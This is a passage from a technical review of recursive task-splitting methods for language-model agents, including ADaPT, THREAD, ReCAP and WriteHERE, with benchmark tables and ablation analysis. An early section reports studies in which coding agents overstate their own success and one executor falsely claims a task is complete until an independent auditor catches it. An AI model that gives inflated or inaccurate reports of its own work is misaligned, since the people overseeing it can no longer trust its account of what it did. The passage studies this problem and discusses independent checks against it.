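More recent models also overrate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require substantial changes to real software. A second agent using the same model then reviewed each change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

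| Model | Actual success | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The reviewers' estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. Given one correct and one incorrect change, the GPT reviewer would rate the correct one higher about 58% of the time, the Claude reviewer 55% and the Gemini reviewer 51%, where guessing gives 50%. If the estimates were merely too high across the board, a system like ADaPT could require a higher estimate before accepting a result, but no threshold can separate successes from failures well when their estimates overlap this much.

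Telling the reviewers to look for bugs lowered the share of failed changes that they rated at least 70% likely to be correct, from 72% to 45%. GPT's confidence, however, fell about equally for correct and incorrect changes, which in ADaPT would trigger more splitting without directing it to the right tasks. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for incorrect changes, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

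These reviewers could read the code but not run it, and an agent that can test its work may judge it better. Still, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found similar overconfidence in newer agents working with their usual tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own final scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%.

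Models are also overconfident before they start a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested on 1,140 Python tasks overestimated its success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Deciding whether to split a task before attempting it would therefore not avoid overconfidence.

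Prasad and colleagues considered self-judged success reliable enough for the tasks they studied, but this seems to conflict with their WebShop result. Where self-judgment isn't reliable, they suggest replacing or supplementing it with outside verifiers, checks between several models, or better-calibrated estimates. These would all raise r in the worked example.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system with such a check. In one of its case studies, an executor stopped at a result that looked right but did not meet the full specification. An independent auditor kept the false claim of completion out of the system's record, so the next executor could work on what was still missing. Later planning relied on the actual state of the document instead of the executor's opinion of it, which seems to be the important part. The reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were also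 separate from the agents they judged, but they had little new evidence and did poorly. A check is more likely to catch what the executor missed if it brings in new evidence, such as a test result or the contents of a file.

### Damage, wrong plans and unanswered questions

Even when the executor recognizes its failure, splitting the task may come too late to help. ADaPT does not undo a failed attempt, so the subtasks start from whatever state the attempt left behind. In a shopping task, for example, splitting cannot reverse a purchase the agent has already made.

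Smaller leftovers from earlier steps can also cause mistakes. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) trained small networks to play TextCraft, with a "manager" that sets subgoals and an "employee" that carries them out. The employee made most of its mistakes when it started with an unusual inventory, such as one full of irrelevant items collected while carrying out an earlier subgoal badly. ADaPT's executors also start with whatever inventory earlier steps left, so they may have the same difficulty.

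A wrong plan is also a problem, because the controller can split a failed subtask further but never has the planner replace it with a different one. If the planner in TextCraft chooses a recipe whose ingredients the agent cannot get, the controller keeps splitting the steps of that recipe until it reaches the maximum depth, and then returns false. The planner can use OR to include alternatives, but it has to produce them in advance. One example in the WebShop prompt checks two products and, if neither fits, searches again with different words.

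An experiment with SCOPE suggests how much revising a plan can help. The employee completed 24% of the tasks when it followed a fixed sequence of achievable subgoals, and 58% when a trained manager could choose other subgoals after a failure. SCOPE is a very different system from ADaPT, but in both, a good plan is of little use once one of its steps has failed.

ADaPT is also hard to apply to question answering. A wrong answer to a factual question looks much like a right one, and no environment signals the failure. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that models would need to get better at evaluating themselves before ADaPT could handle such tasks. In addition, AND and OR combine only reports of success and failure, whereas answering a question in parts also requires combining the answers to those parts, as Decomposed Prompting did. Xiong and colleagues make a related objection, that ADaPT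 has no way to combine retrieval with reasoning.

### ADaPT with newer models

Several later papers used ADaPT as a baseline for their own methods. *ReCode* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran it in environments from the original paper. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Robotouille, a cooking simulation. Every action finishes immediately in Robotouille's synchronous version, but in the asynchronous version some actions take time, and the agent can do other things while it waits. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

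| Environment | Model | ReAct | ADaPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 41.0 | Yu and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.1 | 73.9 | Yu and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.1 | 32.1 | Yu and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o | 76.9 | 72.4 | Wen and colleagues |
| WebShop | GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | Wen and colleagues |
| TextCraft | GPT-4o | 62 | 77 | Wen and colleagues |
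| Robotouille, synchronous | GPT-4o | 38 | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | GPT-4o | 24 | 14 | Zhang and colleagues |

ADaPT no longer has a large advantage over ReAct on ALFWorld, partly because better models improved ReAct so much that there was less left to gain. That doesn't explain why ADaPT did worse than ReAct, with 32.1% against 88.1%. ADaPT first has a ReAct agent attempt the whole task and calls the planner only if that agent reports failure, so it should seldom lose a task that ReAct would have completed. The gap suggests that the two ReAct agents were not equivalent, perhaps because of different prompts or step limits, or that ADaPT's executor often reported failure when it had succeeded. The result is therefore weak evidence against splitting on demand.

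Wen and colleagues tested ADaPT on more generous terms. They allowed it as many steps for each subtask as the other methods had for the whole task, with no limit on the total. ADaPT still completed six fewer of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than ReAct, and it matched ReAct on WebShop.

TextCraft is the exception. It suits ADaPT unusually well because the recipes determine how to split a task and the inventory shows whether a step has worked. Even there, the result depends on the model and the set-up. Lu and colleagues found that ADaPT completed 58% of TextCraft tasks with GPT-4o, compared with the 77% in the table. It also completed 58% with the much smaller Mistral Small 3, but only 13% with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and none with Claude 3 Haiku.

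ADaPT's way of combining subtasks may have been a handicap in Robotouille. It finishes each step joined by AND before starting the next, so the agent cannot easily chop vegetables while something else cooks. Splitting after failure also didn't help with the hardest recipes, the last three of the ten synchronous ones, where neither ADaPT nor ReAct succeeded in any of their 30 attempts. According to the ReCAP paper, ADaPT runs each subtask in a separate context, which scatters the information an agent needs across the levels of the plan and leads it to repeat the same failures.

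## ReCAP and THREAD: what a subtask is told about the rest of the task

Suppose an agent has to plan a five-day trip on a budget of $1,900, and its planner makes the flights one subtask and the hotels another. The hotel search depends on what the flights cost and where the traveller will be each night. The controller can pass on the whole flight search, but that brings back the long context that splitting was meant to avoid. If it passes on very little, as ADaPT does, it may leave out something the hotel search needs.

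Suppose a task takes 60 steps, each step adds 500 tokens to the transcript, and the model reads the whole transcript at every step. It reads 915,000 tokens in total. If the task is split into six subtasks of ten steps, each starting with an empty context, the total falls to 165,000. Giving each subtask a 2,000-token briefing, which the model rereads at every step, raises it to 285,000. If every subtask inherits the full history, the total is 915,000 again.

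*When to Use Subagents* (2026) similarly divides the cost of a subtask into the history it builds up itself and the information it takes from earlier subtasks. The paper proves that splitting a task where one subtask takes information from an earlier one never raises the total cost, provided the system knows the whole course of the task in advance and splits it correctly. Real planners lack that knowledge. Separate contexts also often have to repeat the same information, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

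### THREAD: passing on one line

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's output like a thread in a computer program, which can start other threads and wait for their results. When the model writes a line that ends in a special marker, the controller pauses it and starts a child thread to do what the line describes. The child is the same model with the same worked examples. It can act in the environment or start children of its own. When it finishes, the controller copies the text of its final "print" statement into the parent's transcript, and the parent continues.

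For example, a thread that has to clean a bowl and put it on the countertop can start a child to find a bowl, and that child can start others to check different places. The main thread receives only the result of the search, then either tries again or goes on to washing. The model therefore splits continuously as it works, and only the worked examples guide when it starts a child.

One function turns the parent's transcript into the child's starting context, and another turns the child's transcript into a reply. Designers can choose how much each function passes on, but in these experiments the first passed on only the last line of the parent's transcript. The model can fit more into that line by storing information in a named variable, an idea later developed much further in recursive language models. For example, a shopping agent might save a product's required features as "obj_attributes"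 and mention that name in its request, and the controller then gives the child the full list.

These narrow contexts worked well. With GPT-3.5 and a separate prompt for each type of household task, THREAD completed 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1% for ADaPT. On TextCraft, THREAD completed 93.5% and ADaPT 52.5%. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B, THREAD completed 92% of TextCraft tasks and ADaPT 23.5%. On WebShop with GPT-3.5, THREAD made 49 correct purchases out of 100 and ADaPT made 44, a difference that could be due to chance.

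However, ALFWorld and TextCraft divide fairly easily into self-contained pieces. An agent washing a bowl doesn't need to know which cupboards were empty. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a child that sees only one line may miss useful information, and that a parent may be unable to correct a mistake that the child reports badly. When they removed the variables, success fell slightly with GPT-3.5 and more with Llama-3-8B, so the weaker model seems to have depended more on a well-written handoff.

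### ReCAP: revising the parent's plan

ReCAP (Recursive Context-Aware Reasoning and Planning), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, keeps all levels of the task in one conversation. It works like this:

1. The model writes a short thought and a complete, ordered list of subtasks for the current task.
2. The controller takes only the first subtask. If it is an action that the environment accepts, the controller carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Otherwise, the same procedure starts again for that subtask, in the same conversation.
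3. Once the subtask ends, the controller restates the parent task, the model's latest thought about it and the remaining subtasks.
4. The model revises the remaining list in light of what has happened.
5. The controller repeats steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty.

In ReCAP, the model can change the later items on its list after every step, whereas in ADaPT the planner's subtasks stay fixed once it has written them. When the list runs out, ReCAP's model still judges for itself whether the task is complete.

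The conversation would eventually become very long, so the controller usually keeps only the opening prompt and about the last 64 exchanges. It also repeats the rules of the environment every ten calls. Deleting an old plan does little harm, because the controller restates what remains of it whenever a subtask ends.

A trace from Robotouille, the cooking simulation, shows how a discovery can change the plan. The agent has to cut an onion, but there is lettuce on the cutting board. The game allows the onion to be placed on top of the lettuce, but an item can be cut only if nothing else is on the board. The agent starts repeating actions without making progress. Back at the parent task, the model processes the remaining steps together with the latest observations and identifies the lettuce as the obstacle. It adds a new step, moving the lettuce to an empty table, before the cutting step already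 in the plan. The agent then clears the board and cuts the onion. A ReAct agent in the same situation kept putting the onion on the lettuce and taking it off again.

### What ReCAP achieved and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. They used GPT-4o, except on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where they used GPT-4.1. In FEVER, the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

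| Tasks | Steps needed | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotouille, synchronous | 10–57 | 70 | 38 | 40 |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | 21–82 | 53 | 24 | 14 |
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 91 | 84 | – |
| FEVER | 1–10 | 63.5 | 63.5 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–257 | 44.8 | 39.6 | – |

ReCAP made no difference on the short FEVER tasks but greatly improved results in Robotouille. On the three hardest synchronous recipes, it completed 60%, 50% and 20% of attempts, while ReAct and ADaPT completed none. The SWE-bench result is harder to interpret because the ReAct figure is a published score from a different scaffold.

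ReCAP's advantage in Robotouille also holds for models other than GPT-4o. On three of the recipes, ReCAP raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 57% to 87% and that of the smaller Qwen2.5-32B from 10% to 33%. In *HaReCAP*, a different research team (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested ReCAP with Qwen3.5-27B. It completed 75% of the synchronous tasks and 46% of the asynchronous ones, compared with 22% and 6% for ReAct.

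It is expensive, though. Making one simulated cheeseburger with GPT-4o took an average of 75 model calls and cost $7.77. Running all 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40, compared with $37.89 for ReAct. Liu and colleagues found that in successful runs, between 24% and 46% of the calls only turned a simple subtask into the exact wording of an action, such as adding "using robot1" to an instruction to pick up an onion. Each of these calls still included the shared conversation. Replacing some of them with rules drawn from earlier successful runs saved 15% to 20% of the tokens on tasks that both versions solved, with little change in the success rate.

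It is less clear that ReCAP works because of the shared conversation. Unlike ADaPT, it also splits tasks before trying them and revises its plan after every step. Zhang and colleagues tested several variants on the cheeseburger recipe, but none that kept the revisions and gave each subtask its own context. Limiting the system to two or three levels cut the success rate from 80% to 0% and 10%, respectively. Keeping fewer old messages made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent needed the restated plan more than a long shared history.

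### Task-Decoupled Planning: repairing only the subtask

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, argue for keeping subtasks apart. In their system, Task-Decoupled Planning, a "supervisor" model splits the task and records which subtasks depend on which others. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time. Both see the descriptions of the overall task and the current subtask, the results of any subtasks it depends on, and their own actions and observations. If something goes wrong, the planner rewrites only that subtask's plan.

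After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor reviews the history and can reword, add or remove unfinished subtasks in the parent's plan. ReCAP revises its plan this way after every step.

One of their examples is a trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a $1,900 budget. The first subtask chooses the cities. The flight and hotel searches both depend on that choice but not on each other. During the flight search, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned day, so the planner looks for another way to travel. The hotel search doesn't receive this information.

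Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps irrelevant detail out of the hotel search. But the problem with the return journey may be relevant. If the traveller has to leave from another city, the last night's hotel may be in the wrong place, and a more expensive journey leaves less money for rooms. If the hotel search were unfinished, the supervisor could pass this on in its review. Once the search has finished, the supervisor cannot reword it, and it is instructed not to add a subtask that resembles a completed one.

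Meeting every constraint at once proved hard on TravelPlanner, a set of such trips. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning produced a plan that met them all for one of 120 trips, as did Plan-and-Act, which revises a single plan for the whole task. With GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled Planning produced no such plans and Plan-and-Act produced three. Task-Decoupled Planning did better on individual requirements with DeepSeek-V3.2, meeting 32.5% of the "hard" constraints, compared with 15% for the best alternative.

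On the other two test sets, it did about as well as ReAct. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it answered 73% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 72% for ReAct. With GPT-4o, it answered 69% correctly, compared with 73% for ReAct. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, it scored slightly lower than ReAct with DeepSeek-V3.2 and slightly higher with GPT-4o.

The paper's headline efficiency figure, a reduction in tokens of up to 82%, comes from comparing the system with Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA. The reduction was 70% to 75% in ScienceWorld, and Li and colleagues give no figure for TravelPlanner. They counted only output tokens, the text that the models wrote. A narrow context mainly reduces the text that models read, so the measurement doesn't show how much the narrow context itself saved.

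### Letting subtasks ask each other

A subtask can get information from earlier subtasks while it runs, so the system doesn't have to decide in advance everything it will need. Liu and Li (2025) describe such a system, IFD (Interactions For task Decomposition), in *A Training-free LLM Framework with Interaction between Contextually Related Subtasks*. IFD stores the full transcript of every completed subtask, but starts a new subtask with only a short overview of each earlier one. If the model needs more, it names an earlier subtask and writes a request. The controller reloads that subtask's transcript, the model works out a reply, and only the reply goes into the new subtask's context.

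The earlier subtask can also take further actions. On WebShop, a subtask that has to buy a product can have the search subtask go back to the right page of results, so the buying subtask doesn't have to process all the pages in between.

The new subtask has to know which earlier subtask to ask, and the overviews help a lot with this. In an experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, Liu and Li replaced the overviews with the goals that the planner had originally set. The share of requests that were for information the earlier subtask didn't have rose from 3.4% to 14.4%, and the total number of requests rose from 89 to 180. A goal describes what a subtask was meant to achieve, but the subtask may have finished without achieving it. Some overviews also contained the answer already, so the new subtask didn't need to ask.

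With GPT-4, IFD answered 52% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 44% for ReAct. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 43% and 31%. On WebShop with GPT-3.5, it made 48 correct purchases out of 100, four more than ADaPT. Liu and Li took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and did not test IFD without the requests, so it's hard to say how much the requests contributed. They left out ALFWorld because its subtasks don't need information from each other, which may also be why THREAD did so well there.

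### Comparing shared and separate contexts

None of these papers compares ReCAP with Task-Decoupled Planning. Zhang and colleagues also left THREAD out of their comparison because it needed detailed examples for each subtask and they could not control its recursion well enough to get reliable results. But other experiments have varied the context while keeping more of the system the same.

*RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot-control system in which subagents handle individual subgoals and send written reports to a main agent. The paper compares this system with a single agent that has the same tools and instructions but does everything in one continuous conversation. Over 120 trials, the single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. It succeeded in 40.8% of trials, compared with 45.0% for the system with subagents. This is a difference of only five trials, so the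 experiment is much better evidence that subagents lower cost than that they improve the success rate.

Using separate agents adds coordination work. In a software task from *Spine* (2026), the parent agent tried fourteen times to create child agents and made twelve calls just to wait for them. Spine instead keeps the tree of subtasks inside one agent's context. When a subtask is complete, the agent replaces its details with the result but keeps the information that unfinished parent tasks still need. This gives some of the benefit of a narrow context without a handoff to another agent.

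A shared context can also spread mistakes. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested this with conclusions that had gone out of date. In one task, a child agent has to say which category of spending is highest. The parent first concluded that it was groceries, but later transactions put dining ahead. The child always gets the full list of transactions, so it can work out the answer for itself. In the "fresh" condition it gets nothing else. In the "selected" condition it also gets the correct conclusion, and in the "full" condition it gets the correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of the old one. These are the approximate accuracies of four Qwen3 models on this kind of task and a similar counting task, with 32 copies in the full condition:

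| Model size (parameters) | Fresh | Selected | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |

The outdated conclusion made the 1.7-billion-parameter model do worse than if it had inherited nothing. It had little effect on the two larger models, but only because they were also given the correct conclusion. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left only the outdated one, these models' accuracy fell to 10% and 6%, even though they still had all the transactions.

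This finding suggests a risk for narrow contexts too. A full history that contains an old conclusion will often also contain the correction. A short handoff that includes only the old conclusion could do more harm than a full history or no handoff.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. Few real transcripts would repeat a mistake 32 times, and the models were much smaller than those that usually run agents. In a smaller test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the harm disappeared when the old conclusions came first.

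The selected condition was also idealized, because the researchers chose exactly the right information to pass on. In a working system, a model has to make that choice. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to an "orchestrator", which writes each subagent's instructions and picks its context, tools and model. Selected context again worked better than full context. But an orchestrator can pass on only what it identifies as relevant. In the trip example, it would have to identify a missing flight from Peoria as relevant to the hotel search.

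## WriteHERE: retrieval, reasoning and writing in one recursive plan

Writing a report on whether a town should buy electric buses involves looking up prices and ranges, working out what they mean for the town's routes, and writing down the conclusions. ADaPT, THREAD and ReCAP would treat all three as the same kind of subtask. Xiong and colleagues think this works poorly for long documents. Retrieval brings in outside information, reasoning transforms information the system already has, and writing changes the document, so a sensible way to split one may not work for another.

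WriteHERE labels every subtask as retrieval, reasoning or writing, and keeps splitting tasks while it writes. The method is called *heterogeneous recursive planning* because the parts of a plan differ in kind. It is also a reaction to systems that finish an outline before they start writing, and so can't easily adapt to what they find along the way, such as a fact that makes half the outline pointless.

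### What each type reads and changes

The types differ in what a task reads and what it changes. *Memory* here means the stored results of earlier tasks.

| Type | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | outside sources, such as the web | memory |
| Reasoning | memory | memory |
| Writing (composition) | memory and the document so far | the document |

Looking up how far a bus can travel on one charge is retrieval. Deciding that it can't cover the town's longest route is reasoning, and explaining this to the council is writing. A task's difficulty doesn't affect its type.

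WriteHERE uses the same three task types for every document and leaves the rest of the plan to the model, whereas in Decomposed Prompting people chose the handlers for each new task.

### How the type guides a split

When the planner splits a task, it gives each subtask a description, exactly one type and a list of the earlier subtasks whose results it needs. The type limits how the planner may split that subtask further. A writing task must end in a writing subtask, since otherwise the system could do all the research and leave the document unchanged. A reasoning step follows retrieval and turns the findings into something the writer can use. A reasoning task can't have writing subtasks, because by definition it doesn't change the document.

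The same topic can therefore lead to different plans. Suppose a subtask concerns electric buses in winter. A retrieval task might split into separate searches for test results and for reports from cold cities. A reasoning task might split into estimating the lost range and then deciding which routes are still possible. A writing task could include all of these steps, but it would have to end with a piece of text.

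### The scheduling algorithm

The controller keeps the tasks in a tree and gives each one a state. An *active* task is ready for the controller to deal with. A *suspended* task is waiting, either for a result it needs or for its own subtasks. A *silent* task has finished. The controller works through the tree like this:

1. Take the first active task.
2. Decide whether the task is atomic, given its type.
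3. If it is, send it to the executor for that type, store the result and make the task silent.
4. If it isn't, have the planner split it, then suspend it. Subtasks that need no other results become active, and the rest start out suspended.
5. Activate any suspended task that now has everything it was waiting for. If a task's subtasks have all finished, combine their results and make it silent.
6. Repeat until the original task is silent.

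An invented example shows the order of events. The request is for a 600-word report on whether a town should buy electric buses, and it includes the lengths of the town's routes. The planner first splits the request, R, into three subtasks:

- 1 (retrieval): find the price, range and running costs of electric and diesel buses.
- 2 (reasoning, needs 1): work out which routes electric buses could cover and what they would cost.
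- 3 (writing, 600 words, needs 2): write the report.

Subtask 2 finds that two routes are close to the limit of the buses' range. The planner has this result when it comes to split subtask 3, so it adds a search that was not part of the original plan:

- 3.1 (writing, 300 words): compare the costs.
- 3.2 (retrieval): find out how much range the buses lose in cold weather.
- 3.3 (reasoning, needs 3.2): decide whether the two long routes would still work in winter.
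- 3.4 (writing, 300 words, needs 3.1 and 3.3): recommend which routes should switch.

The table shows the state of every task after each step.

| Step | Active | Suspended | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split R | 1 | R, 2, 3 | none |
| Search for prices and ranges (1) | 2 | R, 3 | 1 |
| Compare the routes (2) | 3 | R | 1, 2 |
| Split 3 | 3.1, 3.2 | R, 3, 3.3, 3.4 | 1, 2 |
| Write about costs (3.1) | 3.2 | R, 3, 3.3, 3.4 | 1, 2, 3.1 |
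| Search for winter range (3.2) | 3.3 | R, 3, 3.4 | 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 |
| Decide on the long routes (3.3) | 3.4 | R, 3 | 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 |
| Write the recommendation (3.4) | none | none | all |

After the last step, subtask 3 has no unfinished parts, so the controller closes it and then R. The finished report is the text from 3.1 followed by the text from 3.4. The system had already written half of it when it looked up the effect of cold weather, which would be impossible in a system that does all its research before writing.

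### A plan for a short story

One example published with WriteHERE is a 5,000-word story about a couple and their dog at a snowbound cabin. The story had to include a hike, a blizzard, a bear and the twist that it was all a dream. The model first designed the characters, then the setting, then the plot. It divided the writing into five sections of 1,200, 1,500, 1,300, 500 and 500 words, then split the two longest into scenes of 400 to 500 words, with design steps before most scenes. The plan has three levels of subtasks below the request. The executors carried out 18 subtasks directly, nine of them reasoning and nine writing.

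Information passed between the pieces fairly well. The dinner scene mentions a folk song that Kevin, the boyfriend, hummed in the car in the opening section. In the plan, that scene depends only on its own design step, so either the call that designed the scene or the call that wrote it must have had access to the earlier text.

The joins between sections are weaker. The section about the bear ends with the narrator waking up in the dark cabin, but in the next section, which was supposed to reveal the dream, the narrator wakes up again at dawn. The bear section also calls the hike a dream before the bear appears, which spoils the twist. Both subtasks had the correct type, but one had to cover the bear and its "immediate aftermath" and the other the revelation, so waking up could belong to either.

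### When splitting stops

ADaPT stops splitting a task once an attempt succeeds, a rule that is hard to apply to writing. There is no inventory to check whether a section is good enough, and a model that has just written 500 words on the right topic will probably report success.

WriteHERE decides whether to split a task before attempting it. It stops splitting when a piece is simple enough for the executor of its type, so what counts as atomic differs between a search and a chapter. In the cabin story, the system carried out every reasoning task directly and split only writing tasks. It wrote the 1,200-word opening in one go but split the 1,300-word section, so length was not the only consideration.

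Deciding in advance avoids relying on self-judged success, but it requires the system to predict what an executor can do. Models are not very good at that either, as RDD's needless splitting of short lists showed. Deciding in advance also leaves the system without a response to failure. The scheduling rules treat a search as finished even if it finds nothing useful, so the reasoning step after it has to use whatever information is available. The planner may add another search during a later writing task if it detects that information is missing.

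### The fiction test

Xiong and colleagues tested story writing on 230 prompts from the Tell Me A Story collection, asking for 2,000 words per story. One baseline gave the model only the prompt. The other, Agents' Room, has four planning agents, for conflict, character, setting and plot, and five writing agents, one for each part of a story from exposition to resolution.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the stories in pairs. It compared each pair seven times in each order, because such judges tend to favour a story for its position, and the majority decided whether one story won or the two tied. The researchers then converted the wins, losses and ties into a score for each method with the Davidson model, a standard way to rank competitors when draws are possible. If two methods have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins is

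a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν (nu) sets how common ties are. The formula for the second method has b on top, so the ratio of wins to losses is simply a/b. The published scores appear to be these strengths, scaled to average about 1 across the five methods. On that reading, they also give the share of decided comparisons, those without a tie, that the full system would win:

| Version | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: full system wins | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: full system wins |
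|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.270 | 89% | 0.025 | 99% |
| Agents' Room | 0.869 | 71% | 0.694 | 80% |
| WriteHERE without types | 0.717 | 75% | 0.512 | 85% |
| WriteHERE without recursion | 1.100 | 66% | 0.918 | 76% |
| Full WriteHERE | 2.143 | – | 2.852 | – |

Removing the types hurt performance more than removing recursion did, with both models. Without types, WriteHERE did worse than Agents' Room, which uses a fixed plan. Recursive splitting therefore beat a good fixed plan only when the planner also had some guidance about what kinds of subtask to create.

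Recursion also helped some aspects of the story more than others. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 1.470 for plot, close to the 1.307 for the version without recursion. The gap was wider for the development of characters and setting, where the scores were 1.967 and 1.041. A single plan may be enough to give a short story a decent plot, while the extra design steps before each scene supply the detail.

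Both ablations (tests with part of the system removed) took out more than one thing. The version without recursion made its whole plan in one step, so it lost the deeper levels and could not plan later scenes after writing earlier ones. The version without types lost both the labels and the splitting rules that go with them. Without those rules, a planner may design less before it starts to write. If so, telling it to think through each scene first might make up much of the difference, even without types.

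WriteHERE's lead over Agents' Room grew with the length of the story. On 60 prompts suited to longer stories, the judge rated the two systems about equal on more than half of the 2,000-word stories, but WriteHERE's lead was larger at 4,000 and 8,000 words. Agents' Room always has five writing agents, so each must write about 1,600 words of an 8,000-word story, while WriteHERE can keep dividing the text into short scenes. The growing lead is what one would expect if the length of each piece matters, though the experiment doesn't test that separately.

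No person compared these stories for the ranking. In earlier work, this kind of evaluator, developed for Agents' Room, agreed fairly well with human readers, with a rank correlation of 0.62 where 1 would be perfect agreement. But a model might still rate some writing more highly than a human reader would, such as the cabin story's heavy use of similes, especially in the dream. The gap between WriteHERE and Agents' Room with GPT-4o was widest for language use, at 2.233 against 0.680.

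The comparison with a single prompt is also dated. *MUSE* (2026), which introduces another story-writing system, compares Agents' Room with a single prompt on newer models. On WritingBench, the single prompt scored higher with all four models, by 8 to 14 points. On LongStoryEval, it scored clearly higher with Sonnet 4.6, roughly tied with Opus 4.7 and scored lower with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. These tests differ from Tell Me A Story, and WriteHERE was not among the systems compared, so its advantage may have held up better. Elaborate systems can still help, since the MUSE system beat the single prompt in all eight comparisons, although by only 0.05 points in one.

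### The report test

Story writing didn't involve retrieval, so Xiong and colleagues tested retrieval with WildSeek, a set of 100 topics in 24 fields, each paired with what the user wanted to find out. The topics come from people who used the web version of STORM, an earlier report-writing system and one of the baselines here. STORM asks questions from several perspectives, searches for answers, makes an outline and writes the sections in order. Co-STORM adds a round-table discussion that a user can join. In this experiment a language model played the user, so Co-STORM ran without the human input it was designed for.

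OpenAI's o1-preview graded each report from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| System | Model | Relevance | Breadth | Depth | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | GPT-4o | 4.76 | 4.58 | 4.30 | 4.32 |
| Co-STORM | GPT-4o | 4.36 | 4.22 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| WriteHERE without its planning | GPT-4o | 4.83 | 4.18 | 3.74 | 4.17 |
| WriteHERE | GPT-4o | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 4.51 |
| STORM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.66 | 4.63 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
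| Co-STORM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.87 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.82 |
| WriteHERE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.96 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| WriteHERE | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.97 | 4.94 | 4.95 | 4.88 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | commercial service | 4.93 | 4.73 | 4.75 | 4.45 |

WriteHERE beat STORM and Co-STORM on every measure. Its results against Perplexity's service depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the two had the same relevance score and differed by only 0.04 in depth. WriteHERE had a clearer lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mainly in novelty. Several scores are so close to 5 that the scale could hardly show further improvement.

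The planning method made a large difference with GPT-4o. Without it, the system kept the same search agent but lost more than a point in depth and fell below STORM in both depth and breadth. Good search results were evidently not enough by themselves. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, benefited less from the method on relevance and novelty, the measures where it had the least and the most room to improve. Without the method, its relevance fell only from 4.97 to 4.94 and its novelty from 4.88 to 4.80, while Claude's novelty fell from 4.82 to 4.46.

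None of the four grades measures whether a report is accurate. WriteHERE's published sample report, on DeepSeek-R1, lists GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems as 98.2%, above R1's 97.3% and OpenAI o1's 96.4%. GPT-4 was an older model and much weaker at mathematics than either, so the figure is almost certainly wrong. The report cites a source for it without comment. The reasoning steps between retrieval and writing ought to catch such errors, and a grade for accuracy would have shown how often they do.

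### What the ablations leave open

The strongest evidence for separating task types comes from the fiction experiment, which used only two types, reasoning and writing. It suggests that designing a scene separately from writing it helps. The experiment can't show whether separating retrieval from reasoning also helps, because the system never retrieved anything.

The report test had all three task types, but its ablation removed the whole planning method, including recursion, task types and the order of work, so the drop in depth could be due to the loss of any of these. Xiong and colleagues link it to recursive planning, which is plausible because splitting a topic further leads to more detail.

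A direct test of the distinction between retrieval and reasoning would merge them into one type of task and keep the recursion and the search agent. If reports got worse, that would suggest the distinction helps. The additional experiments in the appendix test other things. One compares two versions of STORM's code to make sure the baseline was strong. Another varies the number of discussion turns in Co-STORM and whether it has a simulated user.

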